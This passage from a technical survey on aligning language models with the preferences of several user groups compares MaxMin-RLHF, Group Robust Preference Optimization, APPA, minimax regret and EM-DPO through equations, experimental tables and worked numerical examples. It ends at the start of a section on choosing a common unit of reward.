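A few choices can clearly show which group a person belongs to. If one reward model gives each of a person's ten choices a probability of 0.8 and the other gives each a probability of 0.4, the ten choices together are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely under the first. In the main experiments, which mixed 60 simulated users from two groups, the procedure had assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds.

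The language model then trains on the maximin objective

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r_u$ is group $u$'s reward and the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. At each iteration, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest value and makes one reinforcement-learning update towards that group's reward. This assumes that the groups' rewards are on a common scale. The method has no partial weights, so a group whose reward has reached a ceiling below everyone else's would receive every update.

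The first experiment trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. Simulated users who wanted positive reviews supplied 80% of the comparisons, and users who wanted short ones supplied 20%. Training with a single reward made the reviews very positive but left them long, while MaxMin-RLHF made them positive and short. The two groups were easy to reconcile because neither cared much about what the other wanted and a review can be both short and positive.

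The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and three pairs of groups with more obviously opposed tastes. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers better than the original model's by each group's taste. When the groups in a pair differed in size, the first group was the majority.

| Training | Simple | Expert | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
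|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8% | 44.0% | 55.6% | 51.7% | 55.6% | 48.9% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8% | 48.0% | 52.1% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 46.7% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

At a ratio of ten to one, the single reward left all three minorities worse off than the original model. MaxMin-RLHF improved on the original for all six groups. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe training its reward models on equal numbers of users from each group, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row. MaxMin-RLHF's average gain over that row was 4.3 points for the second group in each pair and 1.4 for the first. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so chance could move a single figure by about 7 points.

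Results improved for both groups in every pair, which also suggests that their tastes were less opposed than the descriptions imply. Perhaps both groups liked some of the same improvements over the original answers. The experiment is good evidence that training on one reward can leave a minority poorly served, but it did not include a group that training could not satisfy.

### When the worst-off group is also small

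MaxMin-RLHF can prioritize the worst-off group and still have too little data from that group to help it. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the GPT-2 experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF brought the minority close to parity with the majority only when the minority supplied at least about 20% of the comparisons, which was its share in the original experiment.

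The reason is that each reward model learns only from its own group. The bound on its estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes four times as much data. Mukherjee and colleagues write each group's reward as a mixture of traits that all groups share. Everyone's data help estimate the traits, so a group's own data are needed only to estimate its mixture. On film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, this method raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF, with the clearest benefits when the minority was small. Zhong and colleagues also estimate shared features from all parties' data before applying a welfare rule.

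Each group's reward implies an ideal spread of answers. The SharedRep-RLHF paper also proves, under its assumptions, that the group with the lowest reward, which the maximin rule selects, is the one whose ideal spread has the highest entropy, meaning that it is closest to even. A group's spread is nearly even when its reward hardly distinguishes one answer from another. That can happen because its members care little, or because they want opposite things and their choices cancel out. In the second case, the maximin rule would favour the group because it is divided.

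### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Group Robust Preference Optimization dispenses with separate reward models. Ramesh and colleagues apply the worst-group idea directly to the DPO loss:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{g}\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)\;=\;\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_{g}\alpha_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)$$

The weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. The two sides are equal because the largest weighted average of several losses puts all the weight on the highest. In practice the weights shift gradually. Let $N$ be the total number of comparisons and $N_g$ the number from group $g$. Each training step then goes as follows:

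1. Draw one comparison from the pooled data, so that group $g$ comes up with probability $N_g/N$.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that comparison and multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta_\alpha N\ell/N_g}$, where $\eta_\alpha$ is a step size for the weights.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Update the model with the comparison's gradient, multiplied by $\alpha_gN/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ makes up for differences in group size. A group with 5% of the data comes up once in 20 draws on average, but each of its losses counts 20 times. Before rescaling, the logarithm of a group's weight therefore rises by $\eta_\alpha\mathcal{L}_g$ per step on average, whatever the group's size. Starting from equal weights, the expected log ratio for two groups after $T$ steps is

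$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_2}\right]=\eta_\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathcal{L}_1(t)-\mathcal{L}_2(t)\big)$$

The weights depend on accumulated loss, as in Group DRO, so a group can keep a large weight for some time after its loss has fallen.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that the error in the worst group's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of training steps, when the loss is convex, for example when training changes only the model's last layer. The proof applies to the parameters averaged over the whole run. The bound gets worse as the smallest group's share falls, because rare but heavily weighted comparisons make training noisy.

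In small synthetic tests with two groups, the method usually had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary training. When the groups differed only in size, giving each group the same total weight did almost as well. The adaptive weights helped more when one group was also harder to learn. In some of these tests, the squared-loss variant had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary training but chose worse answers as measured by the groups' true rewards. The paper attributes this to overfitting.

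### The five-country experiment

The main experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer. Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on answers from Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Each prompt named the country. They first trained the model to give each country's most common answer, then trained it on comparisons in which that answer was preferred to a randomly chosen alternative.

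This second stage used Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces the DPO loss with

$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

where $h$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the other. DPO can push a preference towards certainty when the data show the same answer winning every time, whereas IPO aims for a fixed margin.

Two of the five groups had lower accuracy than the others before this stage, and the algorithm raised their weights. Averaged over five runs, the worst group's loss and accuracy were better than under ordinary IPO, and the gap between the best and worst groups narrowed. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, the two groups were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of any country and Egypt had almost as much as Nigeria, so a shortage of data would not explain their lower accuracy. The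 original model may have contained less information about opinion in those two countries.

The training comparisons left out disagreement within countries. If 60% of people in a country chose one answer and 40% chose another, the data recorded the first as the winner every time. This made the labels for each country and question consistent, so a good enough model could fit all of them. Naming the country also let the model answer differently for each one. The experiment shows that extra weight can help a group that is hard to learn if its loss can still fall, but it does not test the effect on a group whose loss cannot.

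### A group split 60/40

Suppose a developer keeps every individual choice, and 60% of such a group prefer one answer in every pair while 40% prefer the other. In a second group of equal size, the split is 95 to 5. Both groups start at the usual DPO loss of 0.693 nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm). The lowest losses they can reach are 0.673 and 0.199, so training can lower the first group's loss by at most 0.02, compared with 0.49 for the second. Once both groups reach these minimums, their losses differ by 0.474. If the weights start equal and the step size is 0.01, the expected log ratio of the weights after 1,000 updates at this gap is $0.01\times1{,}000\times0.474=4.74$, or a ratio of about 115 to 1. The first group then has more than 99% of the weight, even though further training can't lower its loss.

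How fast the weight shifts depends heavily on the settings. Ramesh and colleagues used a step size of 0.5 in their synthetic DPO tests, and 20 updates would be enough at that size. In the five-country experiment, the step size was only $5\times10^{-7}$, but the IPO loss starts at 2,500 with their value of $\beta$. The IPO floors for these two groups would be 2,400 and 475, so reaching a weight ratio of 115 to 1 would take about 4,900 updates if the step size stayed constant. Their algorithm reduced the step size when progress stalled, which would slow the shift further.

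Whether the imbalance harms the second group depends on what the groups share. If the prompt names the group and the model has enough capacity, each group can get the answers that suit it best. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the policy best for each group separately also solves the worst-group version of the penalised reward problem. At that policy, the average gradient for each group is zero, so even a weight of less than 1% does not harm the second group.

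The second group can still be worse off if the model has not finished learning to serve it. Suppose the group's average loss is close to 0.199 but it still gets poor answers to some rare prompts. If the gap stays at 0.474, the total weight the group will ever receive is $\log2/(0.01\times0.474)$, or about 146 updates at full weight. Equal weighting would give it the equivalent of 500 full-weight updates in every 1,000. The rare prompts might never get enough training, even though the model could learn to answer them without making the split group worse off.

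The risk is greater when the model has limited capacity. The second group's loss could rise from 0.199 to 0.673 without changing the worst group's loss, so the objective does not penalise the increase. If using capacity that the second group needs would bring the split group's loss slightly closer to its floor, the objective favours doing so.

The harm is most direct when both groups have to share the same answers because the model cannot tell who is asking. Let $p$ be the model's probability that a user prefers answer A, and suppose 60% of the split group prefer A. The second group may lean the same way or the opposite way:

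| 95% of the second group prefer | Training | $p$ | Split group's loss | Second group's loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Equal weights | 0.775 | 0.750 | 0.317 | 0.533 |
| A | Worst group | 0.600 | 0.673 | 0.531 | 0.602 |
| B | Equal weights | 0.325 | 0.832 | 0.430 | 0.631 |
| B | Worst group | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

When both groups favour A, worst-group training lowers the split group's loss by 0.077 and raises the other's by 0.214. The model still ranks A above B, but only weakly. When the second group favours B, worst-group training leaves $p$ at 0.5, so the model learns nothing from either group. The weights would settle at 4.5 to 1, because the two losses are equal there. Across both groups, 67.5% of people prefer B, yet a 60% majority for A in one group is enough to keep the model from ranking B higher.

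Some newer methods try to allow for uncertain preferences during training. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the uncertainty as persistent and proposes training that allows for errors in the recorded preference probabilities. *STaR-DRO* (2026) warns that preference datasets often have few observations per group, so reweighting every group can amplify noise. It suggests giving extra weight only to groups with persistently high losses, and capping that weight. A split group's loss is also persistently high, so the method could still give it extra weight, though the cap would protect the other groups.

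Another approach is to reproduce the disagreement within a group. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) introduces Group Distributional Preference Optimization, which trains a model to match the group's range of beliefs. In tests on US opinions with the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, the gap between the model's spread of answers and the real one was 0.068 with this method and 0.352 with DPO, where zero is a perfect match. In one example, DPO leaned towards a belief that 56% of people held, while the new method produced one that 8% held. Matching the range of beliefs represents a divided group more faithfully than always following the majority. But a member of the group would still often get an answer that suits someone else, unless the model also learned which view that member held.

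### Trading the worst group against the average

A developer can also limit how far training favours the worst-off group. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt, subtracts a penalty for unequal performance from the average reward. Its groups are sets of prompts and answers. During training, the method sorts them into easy and hard by looking for the division that makes their rewards most unequal. On hard examples, it also relaxes the penalty for moving away from the reference model, to give the model more room to improve.

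On prompts about harmful topics, GPT-4 preferred this method's answers 40.4% of the time and those from standard reinforcement learning 25.9% of the time, with ties in the rest. Without the penalty for inequality, the figures were 31.1% and 30.1%, so the penalty seems to have produced most of the gain. The hard examples in these experiments could improve, though slowly. When one group cannot improve, however, a penalty on inequality can favor making the other group worse off. Suppose two groups have rewards of 1 and 3, and the developer subtracts their variance from their average. The score is $2-1=1$. Lowering the second reward to 2 raises the score to $1.5-0.25=1.25$, although neither group is better off. Maximin would rate the two outcomes equally because the lowest reward is 1 in both.

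Ramesh and colleagues propose a safer compromise for their own method, which combines the average loss with the worst group's loss:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)\;+\;\chi\,\max_g\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)$$

The developer chooses the fixed weights $\mu_g$ and a number $\chi$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\chi=0$ gives fixed weighting, and $\chi=1$ gives worst-group training. Each group's effective weight is $(1-\chi)\mu_g+\chi\alpha_g$, so it cannot fall below $(1-\chi)\mu_g$. With two groups, equal fixed weights and $\chi=0.5$, each group's weight is at least 0.25, and the ratio between their weights falls from 115 to 1 to 2.9 to 1.

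In the example where both groups favour A, setting $\chi=0.5$ moves $p$ from 0.6 to 0.688. The second group's loss falls from 0.531 to 0.414, while the split group's rises by only 0.017. In the example where the second group favours B, $p$ moves from 0.5 to 0.463, so the model at least leans towards the answer most people prefer.

The compromise doesn't require an estimate of any group's lowest attainable loss, but it limits the extra weight every group can get. Even a neglected group that could improve a great deal would get at most three times the weight of the other group. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work, and the best value depends on why the worst-off group's loss is high.

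## APPA and minimax regret: alternatives to serving only the worst-off group

One way to soften maximin is to mix the average loss with the worst group's loss. Another is to combine all the groups' rewards with a smoother function than the minimum. APPA, a method from 2026, adjusts such a function during training. Both ways of softening maximin still give a group more weight when its reward is low. Minimax regret instead compares each group's reward with the best that group could get, so a group already near its own best gets little extra weight, however low its reward.

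### Between the minimum and the maximum

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, estimate a separate reward for each person and then merge the rewards with the formula

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\alpha r_i}\Big)$$

where $N$ is the number of people or groups. At $\alpha=0$ they use the plain average, which the formula approaches as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero. As $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest reward, and as $\alpha$ rises towards infinity, it approaches the highest.

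If two groups have rewards of 0.4 and 0.8, the aggregate is 0.60 at $\alpha=0$, 0.58 at $\alpha=-1$ and 0.47 at $\alpha=-10$. A small gain for the worse-off group counts 1.5 times as much as the same gain for the other group at $\alpha=-1$, and 55 times as much at $\alpha=-10$. For negative $\alpha$, the aggregate is the same kind of smoothed extreme that Lin, Zhang and colleagues use in Tchebycheff scalarisation.

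Park and colleagues justify the family with six axioms from social choice theory. Under one of them, adding the same amount to everyone's reward should not change which outcome ranks higher. Adding an amount to only one group's reward can change the ranking at every $\alpha$ except zero, which gives the average. A developer who maximises the average will therefore choose the same model whether or not they first subtract each group's best attainable reward, but the subtraction may lead to a very different choice if they maximise the minimum.

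Park and colleagues also consider people who misreport their preferences to gain influence. Any rule that favours groups with low rewards gives a group a reason to report lower rewards than it gets. The researchers propose charges that make honest reporting each person's best strategy.

### How APPA sets the weights

Park and colleagues fix $\alpha$ before training. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, instead give each group its own weight and keep updating it. They work with federated RLHF, in which groups keep their preference data private. A central server sends the model's answers to every group, and each group returns only its rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. Each training round then goes as follows:

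1. The server gives group $g$ a weight $\alpha_g$ proportional to $e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}$, where $h_g$ is a running record of the group's rewards, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one.
2. For each question, it computes $1/(1+v^2)$, where $v$ is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean. The average over all questions is the fairness index, which is 1 if every group gets the same reward.
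3. If the index is at least 0.99, the model trains on the plain average of the rewards. Otherwise it trains on $\log\big(\frac1N\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\big)$.
4. The new record is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the group's average reward in this round.

If one group's record and current reward are both 0.48 and another's are both 0.70, their weights are 0.90 and 0.10. A group's influence on the combined reward is proportional to $\alpha_ge^{\alpha_gr_g}$, so the first group has about 13 times as much influence as the second.

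The return to the average happens while the groups' rewards still differ noticeably. With two groups, the index reaches 0.99 once the lower reward is about 82% of the higher one. With 20 groups, the index would still be just above 0.99 if one group got 0.5 on every question and the other 19 got 0.9. A single neglected group among many could therefore lose its extra weight early.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) tested an earlier version with a fairness threshold of only 0.9. With two groups, rewards would count as fair even if one group got half as much as the other.

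### APPA against the average and the minimum

Srewa and colleagues tested APPA on GlobalOpinionQA, where the groups are countries, and on OpinionQA, where they are demographic groups in the United States, such as Republicans or people with incomes above $100,000. In one task, the model predicted what share of a group would choose each answer to a survey question. In the other, it ranked the answers by popularity. The prompts asked about "a typical group", so one response had to serve every group.

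The table gives the average score across groups, then the lowest group's score. A perfect match scores 1. The "Start" column shows models before reinforcement learning, when they had learned only the most common answer to each question. The two tasks and datasets use different measures of similarity, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Data and task | Model | Start | Average | Minimum | APPA |
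|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, shares | Gemma-2-2B | 0.786 / 0.779 | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.785 / 0.781 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.730 / 0.724 | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, ranking | Gemma-2-2B | 0.339 / 0.329 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
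| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.461 / 0.450 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.360 / 0.351 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| OpinionQA, shares | Gemma-2-2B | 0.835 / 0.714 | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.722 / 0.601 | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| OpinionQA, ranking | Gemma-2-2B | 0.471 / 0.318 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
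| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.402 / 0.253 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.366 / 0.239 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

Of the three aggregation methods, APPA had the best worst-group score in nine of these eleven comparisons. The exceptions were the OpinionQA rankings by Llama and Qwen, where the minimum scored slightly higher for the worst group but had a lower average. When Qwen predicted shares on OpinionQA, the minimum had a higher average score than APPA (0.823 against 0.780). Srewa and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's small size.

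When the models predicted shares on GlobalOpinionQA, the fairness index was above 0.999 for both APPA and the minimum, and about 0.969 for the average. On OpinionQA, the figures for Gemma and Llama were about 0.994 and 0.964. For rankings, APPA's index ranged from 0.82 to 0.89 on GlobalOpinionQA and from 0.70 to 0.72 on OpinionQA, and neither other method scored higher for any model.

### Why optimising the minimum did not always help the worst group

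Training on the minimum usually left the worst group with a lower score than APPA did, and sometimes lower than the plain average did. This is partly because the training reward and the worst-group score use different minimums. As Srewa and colleagues defined it in 2025, the training reward for each question is the lowest reward any group gives on that question. The worst-group score is the lowest of the groups' averages over all questions.

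Suppose one model gives the first of two groups rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 on two questions and gives the second group 0.5 and 0.9, so both groups average 0.7. Another model gives both groups 0.6 on both questions. Training on the minimum favours the second model because its lowest reward on each question is 0.6 instead of 0.5, even though both groups' averages are lower. The fairness index is also higher for the second model, at 1 compared with 0.92. APPA's weights follow each group's average reward, which is closer to what the worst-group score measures.

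The minimum also discards every other group's reward. When groups largely agree, those rewards contain useful information about how to serve the worst-off group.

But some of APPA's advantage probably has nothing to do with fairness. Training on the average reward should produce the highest average score, yet APPA's average was higher in ten of the eleven comparisons. For Qwen on GlobalOpinionQA, training on the average even lowered the average score from 0.730 to 0.726, so that run clearly went badly. As Xin and colleagues found with translation models, a poorly tuned baseline can make a new method look better than it is.

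On the OpinionQA rankings, none of the three methods raised the worst group's score above its starting value for Gemma or Qwen, although the average score rose in every case. The worst group may have wanted rankings that conflicted with the others', or its preferences may have been harder to learn. We can't tell which from the scores alone. Differences of a few thousandths could also be due to chance.

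The scores also depend on predicted opinions. Many countries had data for only some of the survey questions, so Srewa and colleagues used a small model called PluralLLM to estimate each group's distribution of answers. If PluralLLM mispredicts a group's answers, a model could score well for that group while misrepresenting its members.

None of these tests includes a group whose highest possible reward is low. A model that predicts 60% and 40% for a group split 60/40 gets a perfect score, so every group could reach 1 if the model served it alone. In ordinary preference training, the highest possible reward can differ between groups. Suppose the group at 0.48 can never exceed 0.50, while the group at 0.70 could reach 0.90. APPA gives the first group 13 times as much influence as the second. If the second group still reached 0.90, the ratio would rise to about 106 to 1, because APPA responds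 to the level of each group's reward and the gap between them would be wider. The ratio would then stop growing, unlike the weights in Group Robust Preference Optimization, but it would never return to one.

### Subtracting each group's best

Of these two groups, minimax regret concentrates training on the second instead, because its regret is $0.90-0.70=0.20$, while the first group's is only $0.50-0.48=0.02$. The rule would even lower the first group's reward to 0.40 if that raised the second's to 0.80, since both regrets would then be 0.10. Whether a group whose best achievable reward is low should have to accept such a loss is a moral question, but the rule avoids devoting most of the training to a gain of 0.02.

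Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, work out the statistical case for linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of variables. If $\beta_k$ holds the best weights for group $k$, the expected squared error of a model with weights $\theta$ is

$$L_k(\theta)=(\theta-\beta_k)^\top\Sigma_k(\theta-\beta_k)+\sigma_k^2$$

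where $\Sigma_k$ describes how the group's variables vary together and $\sigma_k^2$ is the error that no linear model can remove. Regret is the first term alone. Group DRO minimises the largest sum of the two terms, so a group with enough noise can determine the whole result.

For example, suppose there is one variable with variance 1. The best weight is 0 for a noisy group with $\sigma^2=5$ and 2 for a cleaner group with $\sigma^2=0.5$. Group DRO chooses $\theta=0$, where the losses are 5 and 4.5, because any other choice raises the noisy group's loss above 5. Minimax regret chooses $\theta=1$, where the losses are 6 and 1.5 and both regrets are 1. Compared with group DRO, this raises the noisy group's loss by 1 and lowers the cleaner group's loss by 3.

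Mo and colleagues also examine a rule that maximises the smallest improvement over a common baseline, in this case a model with all weights at zero. The noisy group's best weight is already zero, so no model can improve on the baseline for that group, and the rule selects the baseline. Maximising the smallest gain over the reference model across user groups could fail in the same way, because a single group with nothing to gain would make the reference model the best choice.

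If the variables vary in the same way in every group, the minimax-regret solution is the centre of the smallest ball that contains every group's best weights, with distance measured by the effect on predictions. This solution is insensitive to noise and group sizes, so a noisy group can't dominate it. But it is very sensitive to outliers, so a group with unusual preferences can greatly increase total regret. For example, if 99 groups have a best weight of 0 and one has a best weight of 2, minimax regret chooses 1, which gives every group a regret of 1. Minimising the average loss chooses 0.02, which gives the outlier a regret of 3.92 and every other group a regret of almost zero.

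In the main simulations, Mo and colleagues trained on 100 groups and tested on 10,000 new ones. When all groups had the same noise, Group DRO and minimax regret had the same ideal solution. As the differences in noise grew, the largest regret increased substantially under Group DRO but stayed stable under minimax regret.

They then predicted how long 41,799 kidney transplants would last, using data from 100 medical centres. On the original data, all the methods had similar worst-case regret, and pooled training, which ignores the centres, did slightly better than the rest. Clear differences appeared only when the researchers altered the data from one centre. Adding noise to its outcomes made Group DRO much worse, and changing how its patients' characteristics related to their outcomes made pooled training worse. Minimax regret performed well in both tests. It therefore helps when groups differ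 greatly, but may not otherwise.

### Minimax regret for unlabelled groups of users

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, apply minimax regret to language models when users' groups are not recorded. Their first algorithm, EM-DPO, finds the groups by expectation-maximisation, as MaxMin-RLHF does, but for each group it trains a copy of the language model rather than a reward model. It also gives each user a probability of belonging to each group instead of a single assignment. Each copy is trained with DPO on all users' comparisons, weighted by each user's probability of belonging to that copy's group.

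This gives one specialised model $\pi_k^*$ per group. The regret of a shared model $\pi$ for group $k$ is

$$R_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k^*}[r_k]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k],\qquad r_k(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_k^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The specialised model supplies both the benchmark and the reward, so the developer doesn't need a separate reward model. DPO determines a group's reward only up to an unknown constant for each prompt, but the developer can still calculate regret because this constant cancels in the subtraction.

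Their second algorithm trains the shared model with weighted DPO, measures each group's regret, and raises the weights of groups with high regret. If the shared model serves a group better than the group's own specialised model does, that group's regret counts as zero. A variant that needs less compute trains no new model and instead searches for the mixture of the specialised models that minimises the largest regret of any group.

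Chidambaram and colleagues tested the method with Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. One dataset simulated 1,500 users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan answering survey questions. The other simulated three personalities choosing phrases that suited them. The table shows the regret of each of the four groups that EM-DPO found in each dataset:

| Dataset | Group | Minimax regret | Ordinary DPO | Random choice among specialised models |
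|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 2.84 |
| | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.61 |
| | 3 | 1.73 | 3.18 | 3.54 |
| | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Personality phrases | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.98 |
| | 2 | 3.44 | 4.14 | 6.26 |
| | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.44 |
| | 4 | 1.74 | 1.46 | 4.80 |

Compared with ordinary DPO, the method reduced the largest regret by 46% on the survey answers and 17% on the phrases. But it may not have come close to the true optimum, because the group weights changed only 20 times, with a step size of 0.01. Even if one group's regret had stayed 3 points above another's throughout, its weight would have ended up only about 1.8 times as large ($e^{0.6}$). Some of the improvement could also have another cause, such as a difference in the amount of training.

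Finding the groups can also be impossible if each user compares only one pair of answers. Saravanan and colleagues' result implies that two equal camps with opposite tastes then look the same as people without a preference, however many users take part. Chidambaram and colleagues explain that asking people to pick the best of three answers solves this problem under certain assumptions. Two camps at opposite ends of a scale will rarely pick the middle answer, whereas people without a preference will pick it a third of the time.

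### What the trainer has to know

Minimax regret needs a benchmark for every group, and estimating one raises the same problems as estimating a loss floor for excess risk. In the personality experiment, two personalities had opposite tastes. Even when users chose among three phrases, the best specialised model agreed with only 58% of each one's choices, while models trained on plentiful data with the true labels agreed with 76% and 77%. Regret measured against such a weak benchmark is too low, so a badly served group can look nearly satisfied.

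The benchmark also depends on which models the developer considers. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a bound on regret for one set of available policies doesn't generally apply to another. A developer who switches to a larger model has to estimate each group's best attainable reward again. A new refusal rule could lower a group's best attainable reward and its actual reward by the same amount, so its regret would stay the same even though its members get less.

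Regret can be the ratio of a group's best possible result to its actual result, like the distortion that Brodkey and colleagues measure, instead of the difference between them. This can change which group has priority. If one group gets 0.40 out of a possible 0.50 and another gets 0.75 out of a possible 0.90, the second has the larger difference, at 0.15 against 0.10, but the first has the larger ratio, at 1.25 against 1.20. Ratios give more protection to a group whose best possible result is low.

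Their algorithm also avoids having to estimate the benchmarks. It trains a policy so that, within each group, no fixed mix of answers would win many more comparisons against it than it loses. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and utilities lie between 0 and 1, this is enough to keep each group's ratio, with enough data, below about

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

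where $\beta$ now measures how reliably people choose the answer they like better. The limit is 1.08 at $\beta=1$ and 2.53 at $\beta=5$. It approaches 1 for any group whose members nearly all share a favourite answer that the policy is allowed to give. However, the guarantee covers only a fixed list of candidate answers to a single prompt, and a developer whose model can't tell who is asking still has to estimate what each group could have had.

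## Putting groups' losses and rewards on one scale

A developer who knows the best reward each group could have had must still compare one group's shortfall with another's. Maximin compares how satisfied the groups are, while the utilitarian rule and minimax regret compare gains and shortfalls. Rewards learned from people's choices don't allow either kind of comparison, because choices don't determine the zero point or the unit of a group's reward. A developer who rescales the rewards is therefore deciding how much each group's preferences count.

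### What comparisons reveal about a reward

In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that someone picks one answer over another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. A developer can add any constant $c(x)$ to all of a group's rewards on a prompt $x$ without changing a single probability:

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+c(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, states this as a proposition and warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measure. More data doesn't help, because the constant cancels out of every comparison.

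For maximin, the constant can decide everything. Suppose group 1 picks answer A over B 88% of the time, and group 2 picks B over A 88% of the time. Both sets of rewards below fit those choices:

| Rewards | Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | 2 | 3 | Group 1 |
| | B | 0 | 5 | Group 1 |
| After adding 6 to group 1's | A | 8 | 3 | Group 2 |
| | B | 6 | 5 | Group 2 |

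With the original rewards, maximin chooses A, because group 1 has the lower reward under both answers and prefers A. After the change it chooses B, although nobody's preferences have changed. MaxMin-RLHF, which trains on the group with the lowest reward, would also switch from A to B. The change doesn't affect the utilitarian rule, under which the two answers tie at 5 before the change and at 11 after it.

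Adding the same constant to every group's rewards can change which policy is best under the Nash rule. Zhong and colleagues add one to keep all rewards positive, and they acknowledge that its size can affect the result. For example, rewards of 2 and 3 have a higher product than rewards of 1 and 5. If the developer adds 10 to all four numbers, the products become 156 and 165, and the order reverses. As the constant grows, the Nash rule approaches the utilitarian one.

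Measuring each group by its regret, or by its gain over the reference model, removes any constant added to the group's rewards. But maximizing the smallest gain may prioritize a group that the reference model already serves well over one that is still badly served.

A common unit of reward is harder to set. Inverting the Bradley-Terry formula gives the difference between two rewards as $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of choices that favour the first answer. If one group picks its preferred spelling 99% of the time, the difference is 4.6. If another group picks the safer of two medical answers only 60% of the time, because the answers are hard to judge, the difference is 0.41. The first group's difference is 11 times as large, though its members may barely care about spelling. Disagreement within a group also shrinks the difference, so a group split 60/40 gets 0.41 even if every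 member feels strongly.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. In its model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in reward multiplied by the person's attention, plus a default leaning. Doubling the rewards and halving the attention leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so using a larger reward model or collecting more labels of the same kind can't show which values are correct.

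*ResponseRank* (2025) proposes a way to measure the strength of preferences directly, but it also determines utilities only up to an added constant. It notes that utilities can be compared only between items connected by similar comparisons. Ordinary comparisons don't connect two user groups, because people don't choose between an answer for themselves and an answer for someone else.

### Choosing a unit

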